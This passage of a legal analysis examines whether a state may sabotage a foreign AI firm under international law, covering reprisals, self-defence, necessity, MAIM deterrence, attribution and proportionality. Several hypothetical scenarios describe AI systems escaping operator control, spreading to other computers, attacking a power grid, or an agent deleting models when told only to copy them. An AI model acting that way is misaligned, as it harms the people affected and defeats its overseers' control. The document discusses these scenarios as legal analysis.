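Tsagourias then looks at what states have done. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after a terrorist attack in West Berlin killed an American serviceman. In 1998 it struck sites in Sudan and Afghanistan after the bombing of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. It claimed self-defence both times. But in 1998 it also told the Security Council that it had repeatedly tried to persuade Sudan and the Taliban to stop helping the attackers, and Tsagourias thinks this reasoning belongs to reprisals. He also cites a study by the lawyer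 Derek Bowett, who concluded from state practice up to 1970 that reprisals might be illegal but still accepted. A minority of the first Tallinn Manual's experts thought that states could resort to forcible reprisals in response to cyber operations.

Tsagourias would allow a forcible reprisal only if the original cyber operation was a significant use of force. Otherwise the victim could take only ordinary countermeasures.

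Tsagourias's evidence of practice is weak support for the claim that states consider reprisals lawful. The United States justified its strikes as self-defence rather than as reprisals, which suggests that it did not expect other governments to accept a right of reprisal. Tsagourias answers that the United States uses the language of self-defence partly because it treats every use of force as an armed attack. That explains the choice of words, but the strikes are still not evidence for a rule that the United States never invoked. A government's failure to punish a reprisal also does not show that it considered the reprisal legal.

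Most lawyers agree with Schmitt that the Charter's rules on force have absorbed the old law of forcible reprisals. Allowing limited force could also make disputes escalate, because each side would judge for itself how serious the other's operation was. In 2021 Schmitt and Johnson reported that no state had publicly endorsed Simma's suggestion. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, France, the Netherlands and Finland had all rejected forcible countermeasures in cyberspace. The majority view is therefore the better account of current law, even if Jennings was right that the gap is dangerous.

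### Loosening the other conditions

Corn and Jensen (2018), in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, start from the greater freedom that states have when acting in self-defence than when taking countermeasures. They think that international law places "unrealistic constraints" on cyber countermeasures: states may not act in anticipation of a breach, may not act collectively, have to give notice, and may not take countermeasures against non-state actors. A government that finds these limits too tight has a reason to describe an incident as something graver, so that it can claim self-defence instead.

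Corn and Jensen argue that relaxing the limits would let states respond with less force. Their concern is plausible, since State A would gain a lot from persuading others to call the corruption of a training run an armed attack. But loosening those four limits would mainly help State A begin an outage without warning, or before State B's attack. The ban on force is not one of the four, so State A would still need another justification for physically damaging the firm's data centre.

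### The American view that there is no gap

The United States denies that the gap exists. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Under this view, a victim does not have to show that the force was especially grave, but its response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Johnson describe this view as unique among states.

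The American position is simpler because it needs no special category of forcible reprisals. However, it is hard to reconcile with the court's distinction in *Nicaragua*, or with the Charter's use of "armed attack" in one article and "use of force" in another. Other governments may consider an American response an unlawful use of force even if Washington considers it self-defence.

The United States holds that any use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, but this may not help State A. If Ney's approach requires physical damage, corrupting a training run and deleting models are not force, so State A has no right of self-defence. France accepts more readily that an operation without physical damage can be force, but it still distinguishes force from an armed attack. State A would need both France's broad understanding of force and America's low threshold for self-defence, and neither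 government holds both views.

Even if State A had a right of self-defence, it could use force only if necessary, and only as much as it took to stop the attack or prevent an imminent one. If it could end the attack by blocking the service's access or disabling a server without damaging it, it would have to do that instead. It could not use force to collect $400 million. Destroying the uninvolved firm's data centre would fail the requirement of necessity.

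The law of armed conflict would also limit State A's choice of target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), which covers the law on real strikes against data centres, explains that an attacker must verify that a facility is a military objective before hitting it. If the attacker lacks enough information to conclude that a data centre contributes to military action, it must treat the centre as civilian.

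Self-defence is also a poor fit for covert corruption. Article 51 requires a state to report its measures to the Security Council immediately, which State A could not do while hiding its role.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity can apply in some situations that neither self-defence nor countermeasures cover. Schmitt points out that it requires no earlier wrongful act, and that the victim need not identify the source of the danger, which may not be a state. If State A knows that something is corrupting its systems but cannot tell whether it is State B, a criminal gang or a faulty program, it cannot take countermeasures, but it can consider necessity. The firm's innocence does not automatically rule out necessity either.

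The plea of necessity, however, requires a dire situation. Article 25 of the ILC Articles sets out its conditions, and Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies it to cyber operations.

**An essential interest.** The danger must threaten something essential to the state. Schmitt thinks the plea is most likely to be relevant in cyber operations when critical infrastructure is at risk. An AI programme that runs air defences or hospital systems could qualify, but one that mainly keeps State A ahead of its commercial competitors probably could not.

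**Grave and imminent peril.** In the Danube dams case, Hungary argued that environmental danger forced it to abandon the joint project. The International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but found that the danger was neither sufficiently established nor imminent when Hungary stopped work in 1989. It added that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. State A's losses from a completed attack are not a peril, because they have already happened. A continuing attack could pose one if, for example, a corrupted model was about to go into service in an air defence system.

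The breach must be the only way to protect the interest, so the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one. State A could disconnect the affected systems, keep the corrupted model out of service or restore an earlier version. The plea usually fails on this condition when the operation targets the uninvolved firm.

State A's act must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B or of the international community as a whole. A short interruption at one company might meet this condition, but deleting models that State B's hospitals or banks depend on would not.

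Article 25 also rules out a plea of necessity if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state invoking it contributed to the situation. Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Simma considers the Charter's basic principles on force to be peremptory, and on that view State A could not use necessity to justify physically damaging the data centre. Even if the plea succeeds, it excuses the breach only while the danger lasts, and Article 27 leaves open whether State A must compensate those it harms.

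These conditions rule out all four operations as State A has planned them, but not every operation against the firm. Suppose the firm loses control of one of its models, which begins to attack State A's power grid from the firm's computers. State B does not or cannot respond, and State A's defences are failing. State A could plausibly rely on necessity to shut down those computers, without showing that State B ordered the attack or neglected a duty to prevent it. It might even delete the running copies of the model if nothing less would stop them, because Article 25 does not require the measure to be reversible. Because the justification would rest on the danger those computers posed, it would not extend to the firm's other models.

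### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the test case, State B has already attacked, but some of the most influential proposals for sabotaging AI development concern a rival that has attacked nobody. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to overpower its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Rivals would therefore be prepared to sabotage any state's attempt to become the sole possessor, and fear of sabotage would discourage each state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a dynamic that may soon exist, not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

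Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how a confrontation might develop. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. Other states would first object and seek talks or inspections. If the project continued, they would turn to increasingly serious sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, and that most laboratories' security is too weak to keep out a determined state.

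American policy analysts are also considering intervention. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks). The recommendation does not mention military strikes, although an AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the report as suggesting them.

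Preventive sabotage under MAIM cannot be a countermeasure, because a countermeasure requires both an earlier breach and a state responsible for it. No general rule of international law forbids a country, or a company in its territory, from building a very capable AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt projects they perceive as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack", and that MAIM does not depend on attribution.

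A threat of sabotage may be unlawful even if nobody carries it out. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, describes MAIM as threatening sabotage to coerce rivals into limiting their AI development. Coercing another state over its AI policy is hard to distinguish from prohibited intervention. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also bans threats of force, including a threat to bomb a data centre, unless self-defence or the Security Council would permit the bombing.

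### Self-defence before an attack

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called MAIM's threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively. They suggest that other states could consider a bid for such dominance an act of war.

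Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. On a strict reading, "imminent" means about to happen. Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a more flexible test, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. This is the more promising argument for MAIM, because if superintelligence would make any later defence useless, the last opportunity might come while the system is still in training.

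But the Tallinn experts also required that the other state be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. Training a powerful system is not such a commitment, even if the system could later be used in an attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) identify three things that America's rivals may not know: whether AI can give a state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use that advantage to threaten their survival. They think it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. A government unsure of all three could have good reason to be afraid, but could hardly show that an armed attack was imminent.

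The claim is even weaker when the target is a private developer, because the developer's intentions may differ from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. This perception helps explain why a government might want to sabotage a foreign company, but it does not prove that the company is preparing an attack or that the company's government has decided on one.

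Hendrycks and Khoja also say that rivals would have time to disrupt the project, because most projections allow months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. That weakens the legal case for sabotage, since a government with months to prepare it also has months to negotiate, demand inspections or go to the Security Council.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is useful strategically, but a similar precedent counts against it legally. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter, although Israel argued that it had acted to prevent a future nuclear threat. Grimal and Pollard (2023) propose allowing pre-emptive action against latent rather than imminent threats, but this is more a proposal to change the law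 than a description of it, and they acknowledge that it is controversial.

### Necessity and the loss of control

Necessity fits the loss-of-control argument for MAIM better than self-defence does. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state might lose control of the systems its AI researchers design, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals. A state relying on necessity would not have to show that anyone intended to attack it. If the danger threatened everyone, it could also argue that stopping the project would serve the interests of the international community.

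A state would find it hard to prove that the peril is imminent and that no other response would work. A general fear that advanced AI may become uncontrollable does not meet the standard the court applied to Hungary. Evidence that a particular system was evading its operators and spreading to other computers would be much stronger. There may also be less drastic options. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves recommend transparency and verification, and Patell and Guest discuss ways for the United States to reassure its rivals, including public commitments and limits built into AI systems and hardware. These measures may fail, but a state that has not seriously tried them will struggle to show that sabotage is the only way to avert the peril.

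Necessity might therefore excuse a narrow, non-forcible operation to halt a particular training run in an emergency, but it does not support a standing policy of sabotaging any project that comes too close to superintelligence. Much of the published response to MAIM in 2025 and 2026 concerns whether the strategy would work rather than whether it would be legal. Rehman and colleagues warn that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence. This is also a legal problem, because a government that attacked after misjudging a rival's progress would have committed the first breach.

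### A treaty against superintelligence

Governments could change the legal position by agreeing not to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose Article XII provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to develop superintelligence. The accompanying notes allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort if diplomacy fails, and say that force should stop once the threat is gone.

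A violation of such a treaty by one of its parties would be the earlier breach that MAIM lacks. If State B had promised to prevent superintelligence projects and then allowed one, an injured party could consider a reversible outage as a countermeasure to make State B comply. Airstrikes would still need a separate legal basis. Corn and Jensen list the affected state's consent among the exceptions to the ban on force, so a party might argue that State B consented to Protective Actions when it joined. State B could reply that it had withdrawn its consent before the strikes. A state that never joined would not have breached the treaty or consented to strikes, so the treaty would not make it easier to justify sabotaging its AI companies.

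## Proving that a state is responsible for the attack

The test case assumes that State B's intelligence service carried out the attack. A real government would have to establish who did it, often from server logs and secret intelligence, and whether that person's or group's conduct counts as the act of a state. If the conduct does not count as the act of a state, State A has no right to take countermeasures in response to it, even if State A knows who deleted the models.

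### Government bodies and contractors

State B's intelligence service is a state organ under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, and under Article 7 its conduct counts as State B's even when officers disobey orders. The Spanish government argued for this rule in 1898 on the practical ground that victims usually cannot prove whether an agent acted on orders.

A state is not responsible for purely private conduct. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. If an officer of State B's service attacked State A's programme from home, on his own laptop and over a personal grudge, he would probably be acting privately. But if he used the service's tools and access, State B could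 not escape responsibility by saying he had acted without authorization.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The state is responsible only for the governmental part of their work. If a railway company has police powers, for example, its policing counts as state conduct but its ticket sales do not. Schmitt includes companies that carry out offensive cyber operations for the armed forces under contract, so State B could not avoid responsibility by hiring one to corrupt the training run. But the International Law Commission calls this a narrow category and requires national law to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. If that authorisation is doubtful, State A has to rely on Article 8.

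### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 applies to private people and groups who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not to those who only share its political aims. Instructions, direction and control are each sufficient on their own, but they must relate to the conduct that State A complains of.

International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group before it is responsible for the group's acts. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had heavily subsidised, would be American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", in its *Tadić* judgment. Under that test,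 a state must help plan and supervise an armed group's military operations, as well as finance and equip the group, but it need not control each operation.

Suppose State B's service pays a well-organised hacking group, supplies its malware and helps plan a campaign against foreign AI laboratories. The group then decides on its own to attack State A's programme. The attack is probably State B's act under the overall control test, but not under the effective control test.

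Effective control is the better-supported test of state responsibility. *Tadić* was a criminal trial, and the tribunal had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, not whether Yugoslavia owed reparations. The International Court of Justice reaffirmed effective control for state responsibility in 2007. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly adopted it for cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a worked example about attacks on private companies.

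The stricter test makes it easier for governments to use proxies. Schmitt thinks the available evidence did not show enough Russian control over the hackers who attacked Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 to justify countermeasures against Russia. But a state is still responsible for the support it gives such groups. If State B breached an obligation by funding or training the group, State A could respond to that breach, but it could not treat State B as having carried out the attack.

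### The AI firm's part in the attack

A state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it owns the company. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal held Iran responsible because the government had used its ownership or control of a company to achieve a particular result. Even if State B owned most of the AI firm, State A would need evidence that State B had used its ownership or control in this way.

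In the test case, the firm had no part in the attack, so State A can act against it only to put pressure on State B. This would be different if the firm had helped with the attack.

If the firm sold a model or rented computers to State B's service, State A does not need to attribute the firm's conduct to State B, because the service carried out the attack itself. The sale or rental also does not turn the firm's other business into state activity. Any of the firm's servers that carry the attack are direct targets, but only until the attack ends or the service moves it elsewhere.

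The firm might instead lend engineers to the service. If the engineers work on the service's instructions, what they do there is State B's conduct under Article 8. Their colleagues' work on commercial products is not State B's conduct, and the computers those colleagues use are not a direct target.

If the firm carries out the attack under State B's direction, the attack is State B's breach. State A can demand that State B stop it and can disable the systems the firm is using for it. Only the attack is attributed to State B, so the firm's other services, such as tutoring for schools, do not become direct targets.

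The firm may also do more than State B asked, for example by deleting models it was told only to copy. Schmitt says that conduct clearly exceeding a state's instructions does not count as the state's act. The Commission says that the conduct still counts if the state had effective control of the operation, even when the group ignored particular instructions. State A would therefore want evidence that the service controlled the operation, not merely that it ordered it.

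### Laws that compel companies to help

Some countries require companies to help state intelligence services. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A government that wanted to sabotage a foreign AI firm might cite a law like this as proof that the firm is part of the state.

The law shows that the government can demand help and that the firm would find it hard to refuse, but not that the government demanded help with this attack. A general duty to cooperate is not a grant of public authority under Article 5, and Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control over the particular conduct. In *Nicaragua*, even general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States was not enough, and an unused legal power involves less control than that. If the law were sufficient by itself,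 the conduct of every company in the country would be attributable to the state.

The law can still support other evidence. If State A has found payments from the service to the firm and messages about the operation, the duty to cooperate makes it more plausible that the firm was acting on orders.

### Failing to stop an attack

If State A cannot connect the attackers to State B, it can argue that State B wrongly failed to stop them. The duty to stop them, called due diligence, comes from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

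According to CCDCOE, a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it fails to take feasible measures against a cyber operation that it knew or should have known about. The operation must come from or through the state's territory, cause serious harm to another state, and be one that would have been unlawful if the state had carried it out itself. The state must make a proper effort to stop the operation, but it does not have to succeed.

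This route can be easier to prove, because State A may know where an attack comes from without knowing who is behind it. The location of the servers doesn't prove that State B knows about the attack, but State A can inform State B by sending it the servers' addresses and asking it to shut them down. State B could not then refuse on the grounds that its own law prevents it from interfering with private computers, an excuse the CCDCOE rejects in the air-crash scenario.

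The disadvantage is that State A may have to respond more mildly. Schmitt explains that the law does not attribute the attack to the state that failed to stop it. The countermeasure must press that state to police its territory, and must be proportionate to that failure, not to the whole attack. Suppose a criminal gang in State B causes the $400 million loss, and State B spends two days ignoring State A's request before shutting the gang down. State A could not respond as though State B's own service had deleted the models.

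State B's failure to act may still account for much of the damage. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible for the damage because Albania had failed to warn the ships. If State B could have saved the models by acting on State A's request, State A has a good argument that State B owes compensation for them.

Some governments have not accepted that the duty binds them in cyberspace. Israel said in 2020 that it had not seen widespread practice beyond voluntary cooperation. The United Kingdom said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. New Zealand called the question unsettled in 2020, and Canada said in 2022 that it was still studying it. CCDCOE lists twelve states that do accept a binding duty, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Despite this substantial support, State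 A should expect State B to contest the point if State B has not accepted the duty.

### How much evidence is enough

The ILC Articles do not set a standard of proof. They leave questions of evidence to whichever court hears the dispute. Often no court hears it, so the injured state makes the first judgment about whether another state is responsible for the attack.

A state that accuses another of an attack has no general duty to publish its evidence. Eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have said so. The accusing state can therefore protect its informants and technical methods. However, UN expert groups have said that states should substantiate their accusations, and the accusing state would bear the burden of proof before a tribunal.

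The standard of proof has several versions. In *Yeager* (1987), the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required "reasonable certainty" about who had acted and how they were connected with the state. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the test is whether a reasonable state would act on the same information, given how reliable, direct and specific it is. The Netherlands' standard is "sufficient certainty". According to CCDCOE, international tribunals tend to require clear and convincing evidence, which in practice means that a claim must be substantially more likely than not to be true. A government could therefore reasonably decide to act and still fail to persuade a tribunal later.

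Technical traces seldom prove that a state is responsible. Schmitt cites the first Tallinn Manual for the view that an attack from a government network suggests that the government is involved but does not prove it. An attack from a private network does not even suggest government involvement, because attackers can take over other people's computers. In 2013 a North Korean operation against South Korean banks and media used more than 1,000 internet addresses in forty countries. Finding the AI firm's servers among the sources of an attack would therefore prove little about the firm's involvement and even less about State B's. Schmitt suggests letting a suspected state rebut the evidence where possible.

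### Blaming the wrong state

Suppose State C disguised the attack as State B's work, and State A shut down the firm in State B for 30 days before discovering the deception. Schmitt gives conflicting answers on whether State A acted lawfully. He first says that if the injured state's assessment proves unfounded, its response is not a countermeasure and that state is responsible for its own breach. He then says that a response based on a mistaken but reasonable belief about the attacker's identity is lawful if it meets the other conditions.

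The two statements can't be reconciled by applying the first only to mistakes about whether an act was a breach and the second only to mistakes about who committed it, because Schmitt's first statement also covers identifying the state responsible.

The Commission supports the stricter answer, saying in its commentary that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it turns out to be wrong. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published three years after Schmitt's article, agrees. According to CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act even if it assessed the evidence reasonably.

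Schmitt's more lenient answer has practical appeal because certainty is rare in cyber operations, and a government that waits for it may be unable to stop an attack in time. But the strict rule is fairer to State B, which did nothing wrong and whose firm has lost a month of work. Excusing State A would also leave State B unable to respond with countermeasures, because a state may not take them against a lawful countermeasure.

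The strict rule gives State A another reason to prefer an outage to deletion. If it learns on day 10 that State C was responsible, it can restore the firm's systems and compensate State B for ten days' losses.

### Scenario 05

CCDCOE applies these rules to a fictional dispute in which a flood of traffic disrupts banks and other companies for several days. Investigators later find that malware has also deleted data and disabled some of the companies' computers. A group whose name suggests a link to a hostile neighbouring state claims responsibility, but the neighbour denies any connection. The neighbour does not cooperate with criminal investigations, so the victim state secretly accesses computers there to look for evidence. It traces a minority of the malicious activity to the network of the neighbour's military general staff and identifies two military intelligence officers among the attackers.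 The neighbour says the officers acted on their own, outside working hours.

In CCDCOE's analysis, the use of a military network does not by itself prove that the neighbour is responsible, but identifying the officers does establish that it is responsible for what they did. The victim does not have to show that anyone ordered them to act. CCDCOE treats the officers as having acted in their official capacity. The facts leave this uncertain, because the neighbour says that they acted privately. The best answer to that claim is that they used the general staff's network, which matters for the same reason that the barracks did in *Caire*.

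The rest of the group's conduct is not attributable to the neighbour, because there is no evidence that the neighbour instructed, directed or controlled it. But CCDCOE finds that the neighbour breached its duty to stop the attacks coming from its own government's network, because it should have known about them.

The victim's own intrusion is harder to justify, because the victim entered the neighbour's computers before knowing who was responsible. CCDCOE concludes that the intrusion was a lawful countermeasure, since the neighbour had committed a breach. If the neighbour had been innocent, it could have been unlawful, because under the strict rule on mistakes, lawfulness depends on the facts rather than on what the victim believed.

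CCDCOE argues less convincingly that the search served to induce compliance because it aimed to establish who was responsible. A secret search for evidence puts no pressure on the neighbour to stop or pay, and CCDCOE has to assume that the victim did not need to make a demand first. Some states would not regard the search as a breach, in which case it needs no excuse. State A should not read the scenario as permission to disable the AI firm first and look for proof afterwards.

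### Attacks by AI agents

An AI agent can choose and carry out the steps of an attack with little human supervision. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not change the tests for state responsibility. If a state organ deploys the system, Article 4 applies, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Article 8 matters only if the state works through a private group.

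That is persuasive even when an agent does something its operators did not expect. If State B's service sends an agent to copy State A's models and the agent deletes them, State B is in much the same position as a state whose officer exceeded his orders. State B's lack of intent may still affect whether the deletion was a breach, since prohibited intervention requires intent. Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty rule that would let a state escape responsibility if it had kept a high level of human control and the agent had acted outside its programmed limits. State B probably lacks that defence today.

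*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes three findings that each need their own proof: which state's system carried out the operation, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. The distinction is useful for investigators, but the second finding requires a documented authorisation that identifies the unit or commander, and State B would hold that record and could refuse to release it. Under Article 4, State A only has to show that some organ of State B deployed the agent, not which officer approved it.

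It is harder to hold a state responsible for agents that private companies operate. Suppose one of the AI firm's agents attacks State A's programme without any involvement by State B's government. The attack is not State B's act, so State A has a claim against State B only if State B could have stopped the attack and didn't. A fast agent might finish within minutes, before State B knew about the attack or could act. State A would then have no right to take countermeasures against State B.

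## How much harm the answer may do: proportionality

Even if State A can prove that State B is responsible for the attack, Article 51 of the ILC Articles requires any countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and "the rights in question". A measure that meets every other condition, such as a reversible outage at the AI firm with a demand that State B can meet, is still unlawful if it does far more harm than State B's attack did.

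Article 51 gives no formula for proportionality. In *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission explains that it depends on the size of the injury, the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects. The rights of both the responsible state and the victim count. Three decisions between 1928 and 1997 shaped this approach, and none relied only on comparing two sums of money.

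### German reprisals in Angola

In October 1914, Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. A German official named Schultze-Jena crossed from German South West Africa, now Namibia, into Portuguese Angola with about twenty men. He wanted to arrange food supplies and a postal route, but his interpreter barely knew Portuguese. On 19 October, at the fort of Naulilaa, a Portuguese lieutenant tried to send him to a superior officer at another post. Schultze-Jena refused and mounted his horse to leave. The lieutenant seized the bridle, Schultze-Jena aimed his carbine at him, and the Portuguese soldiers opened fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died.

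Over the next two months, German troops destroyed six Portuguese forts and posts in reprisal. The local population rebelled as the Portuguese retreated, and Portugal had to send an expedition to regain the territory.

In their 1928 award, published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), the arbitrators found that misunderstandings had led to the shooting and that Portugal had not broken international law, so Germany had no breach to respond to. They also wrote that even if the law did not require a reprisal to roughly match the offence, one "out of all proportion" to it was certainly unlawful. *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law*, a book about the case, heads its account of the award "Disproportion évidente" (obvious disproportion).

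This test is loose, since it rules out only extreme responses. The arbitrators did not need to say where the limit lay, because Germany would have lost anyway.

### Pan Am and Air France

The 1978 air services dispute was about a change of aircraft. According to the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan Am planned six flights a week in each direction between the American west coast and Paris, with a change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France refused permission because it thought its agreement with the United States did not allow a change of aircraft in a third country. On 3 May, French police surrounded a Pan Am plane at Orly airport and told its captain to return to London without letting his passengers off.

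Four weeks later, American regulators issued an order that would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France kept out Pan Am's service. The order was due to take effect on 12 July, but on 11 July the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate.

France objected only to the change of aircraft, whereas the United States would have stopped the Los Angeles flights altogether. The Commission accepts in its commentary that the American measure was rather more severe in its economic effect. The arbitrators nevertheless found that it did not appear "clearly disproportionate". They said comparing Pan Am's losses with those of the French airlines would not be enough. The United States had based its air transport policy on agreements with many countries, so the principle at stake was important well beyond one route.

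The arbitrators admitted that neither government had given them enough evidence for a firm answer. One of them, Paul Reuter, accepted the legal analysis but had "serious doubts" that the American measure was proportionate. The decision is also weaker authority than its reputation suggests, because the two governments had agreed that the ruling on Pan Am's rights would bind them but that the opinion on the American order would be only advisory. The order also never took effect, so nobody could measure what it would have cost Air France.

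### Hungary's share of the Danube

In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken a 1977 treaty by refusing to complete the joint project. It then considered whether the effects of Czechoslovakia's response were commensurate with the injury, "taking account of the rights in question".

The court relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, under which all the states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it. It said modern law had strengthened this principle for other uses of rivers too. The court found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia, by taking control of the Danube on its own, had deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, a Hungarian region beside the river. It did not base this conclusion on the cost of the abandoned works or the value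 of the water.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, suggests the importance of the interests on each side helps explain both decisions. Czechoslovakia's financial interests were far less important than Hungary's rights in the river. In the airline dispute, both measures concerned commercial aviation. Margulies thinks it would arguably have been disproportionate for the United States to disrupt French police or financial networks instead.

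The Commission considers a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the one breached, or a closely related one. This helps State A, because the outage it would cause and the attack it would be responding to both target AI development. State A would have a weaker case if it caused the same financial loss by disrupting State B's payment system.

### Self-defence and the law of armed conflict

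"Proportionality" has different meanings in different areas of international law:

| Area of law | What the harm is compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | The injury the victim has suffered, its gravity and the rights at stake | Excessive harm is unlawful even if nothing less would bring compliance. |
| Self-defence | The force needed to end the attack | The defender may do more harm than the attacker if nothing less would work. |
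| Law of armed conflict | The military advantage an attacker expects from a strike | The strike is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. |

Schmitt explains that the rule for countermeasures can be stricter or more lenient than the one for self-defence. If State B would pay only when faced with losses of $2 billion, State A could not inflict them if they were disproportionate to its own injury, even though nothing less would work. If State B would pay after losing $100 million, State A could still cause a $300 million outage, because a countermeasure may exceed the minimum needed as long as it is proportionate and has a proper purpose.

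State A also does not have to reduce its own losses before it responds. If it could have restored some of its models from backups and didn't, State B may owe less compensation, but according to Schmitt this does not affect proportionality.

Margulies thinks that force used in self-defence should also bear some relation to the scale of the attack. In his example, a state whose defence plant suffers a damaging cyber attack may respond against several of the attacker's defence plants, but may not destroy the attacker's entire power grid.

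### Whether a stubborn state may face greater harm

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the need to secure compliance can justify a more severe countermeasure. The injury-based reading limits the harm State A may do to what its injury and the rights at stake justify. The compliance-based reading allows more harm if that is necessary to make State B stop or pay.

Dias finds support for the compliance-based reading in comments that the United States, Japan and Ireland made while the Commission was drafting the ILC Articles. Austria went further in 1992, calling necessity rather than proportionality the "true criterion" for ensuring that countermeasures are not punitive. Dias thinks that two more recent sources, Denmark's 2023 position paper and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, also appear to endorse this reading.

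Denmark says, in the passage Dias quotes, that countermeasures must be "necessary and proportionate", and the United States used similar wording in 2021. Taken literally, these words set two separate limits, so a necessary but disproportionate measure would still be unlawful. But Denmark's wording leaves some doubt, and Dias finds it unclear what some states mean by necessity.

The Manual's position has a different weakness, which lies in its sources. Its commentary on Rule 23, the proportionality rule, cites a paragraph of the Commission's commentary and a 2013 book by James Crawford. According to Dias, neither source suggests that necessity should be part of the proportionality assessment, and both suggest "quite the opposite". She is right about the Commission's paragraph, which lists the size of the injury, the seriousness of the breach, the interests at stake and the position of other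 affected states, but not the need to secure compliance. In the next paragraph, the Commission says that proportionality limits even measures that serve a proper purpose, and that this limit is partly independent of whether the measures were necessary.

Tribunals have mostly supported the injury-based reading. In the 2009 dispute over cotton subsidies, the World Trade Organization's arbitrator noted that the ILC Articles distinguish the purpose of countermeasures from their permissible level. The tribunal in the ADM case came closer to combining the two when it considered Mexico's other ways of pressing the United States, but it treated those alternatives as a reason to restrict Mexico rather than to let it do more harm.

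The best argument for the compliance-based reading is that a rich state may accept a proportionate loss. If State B can absorb $300 million and still refuses to pay, the injury-based reading may leave State A without an effective countermeasure. However, the compliance-based reading sets no clear limit. State A could raise the losses to $1 billion and then $2 billion, claiming each time that State B's refusal proved the previous measure too weak. State A would also be the first to judge how much pressure was necessary. Dias warns that this would legitimise excessive or punitive measures and increase the risk of escalation.

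The injury-based reading is therefore the better one. It also fits the text, since Article 51 refers to injury, gravity and rights but not to what is needed to secure compliance. If State B still does not comply, State A can add acts of retorsion, which Article 51 does not limit.

### How close the match must be

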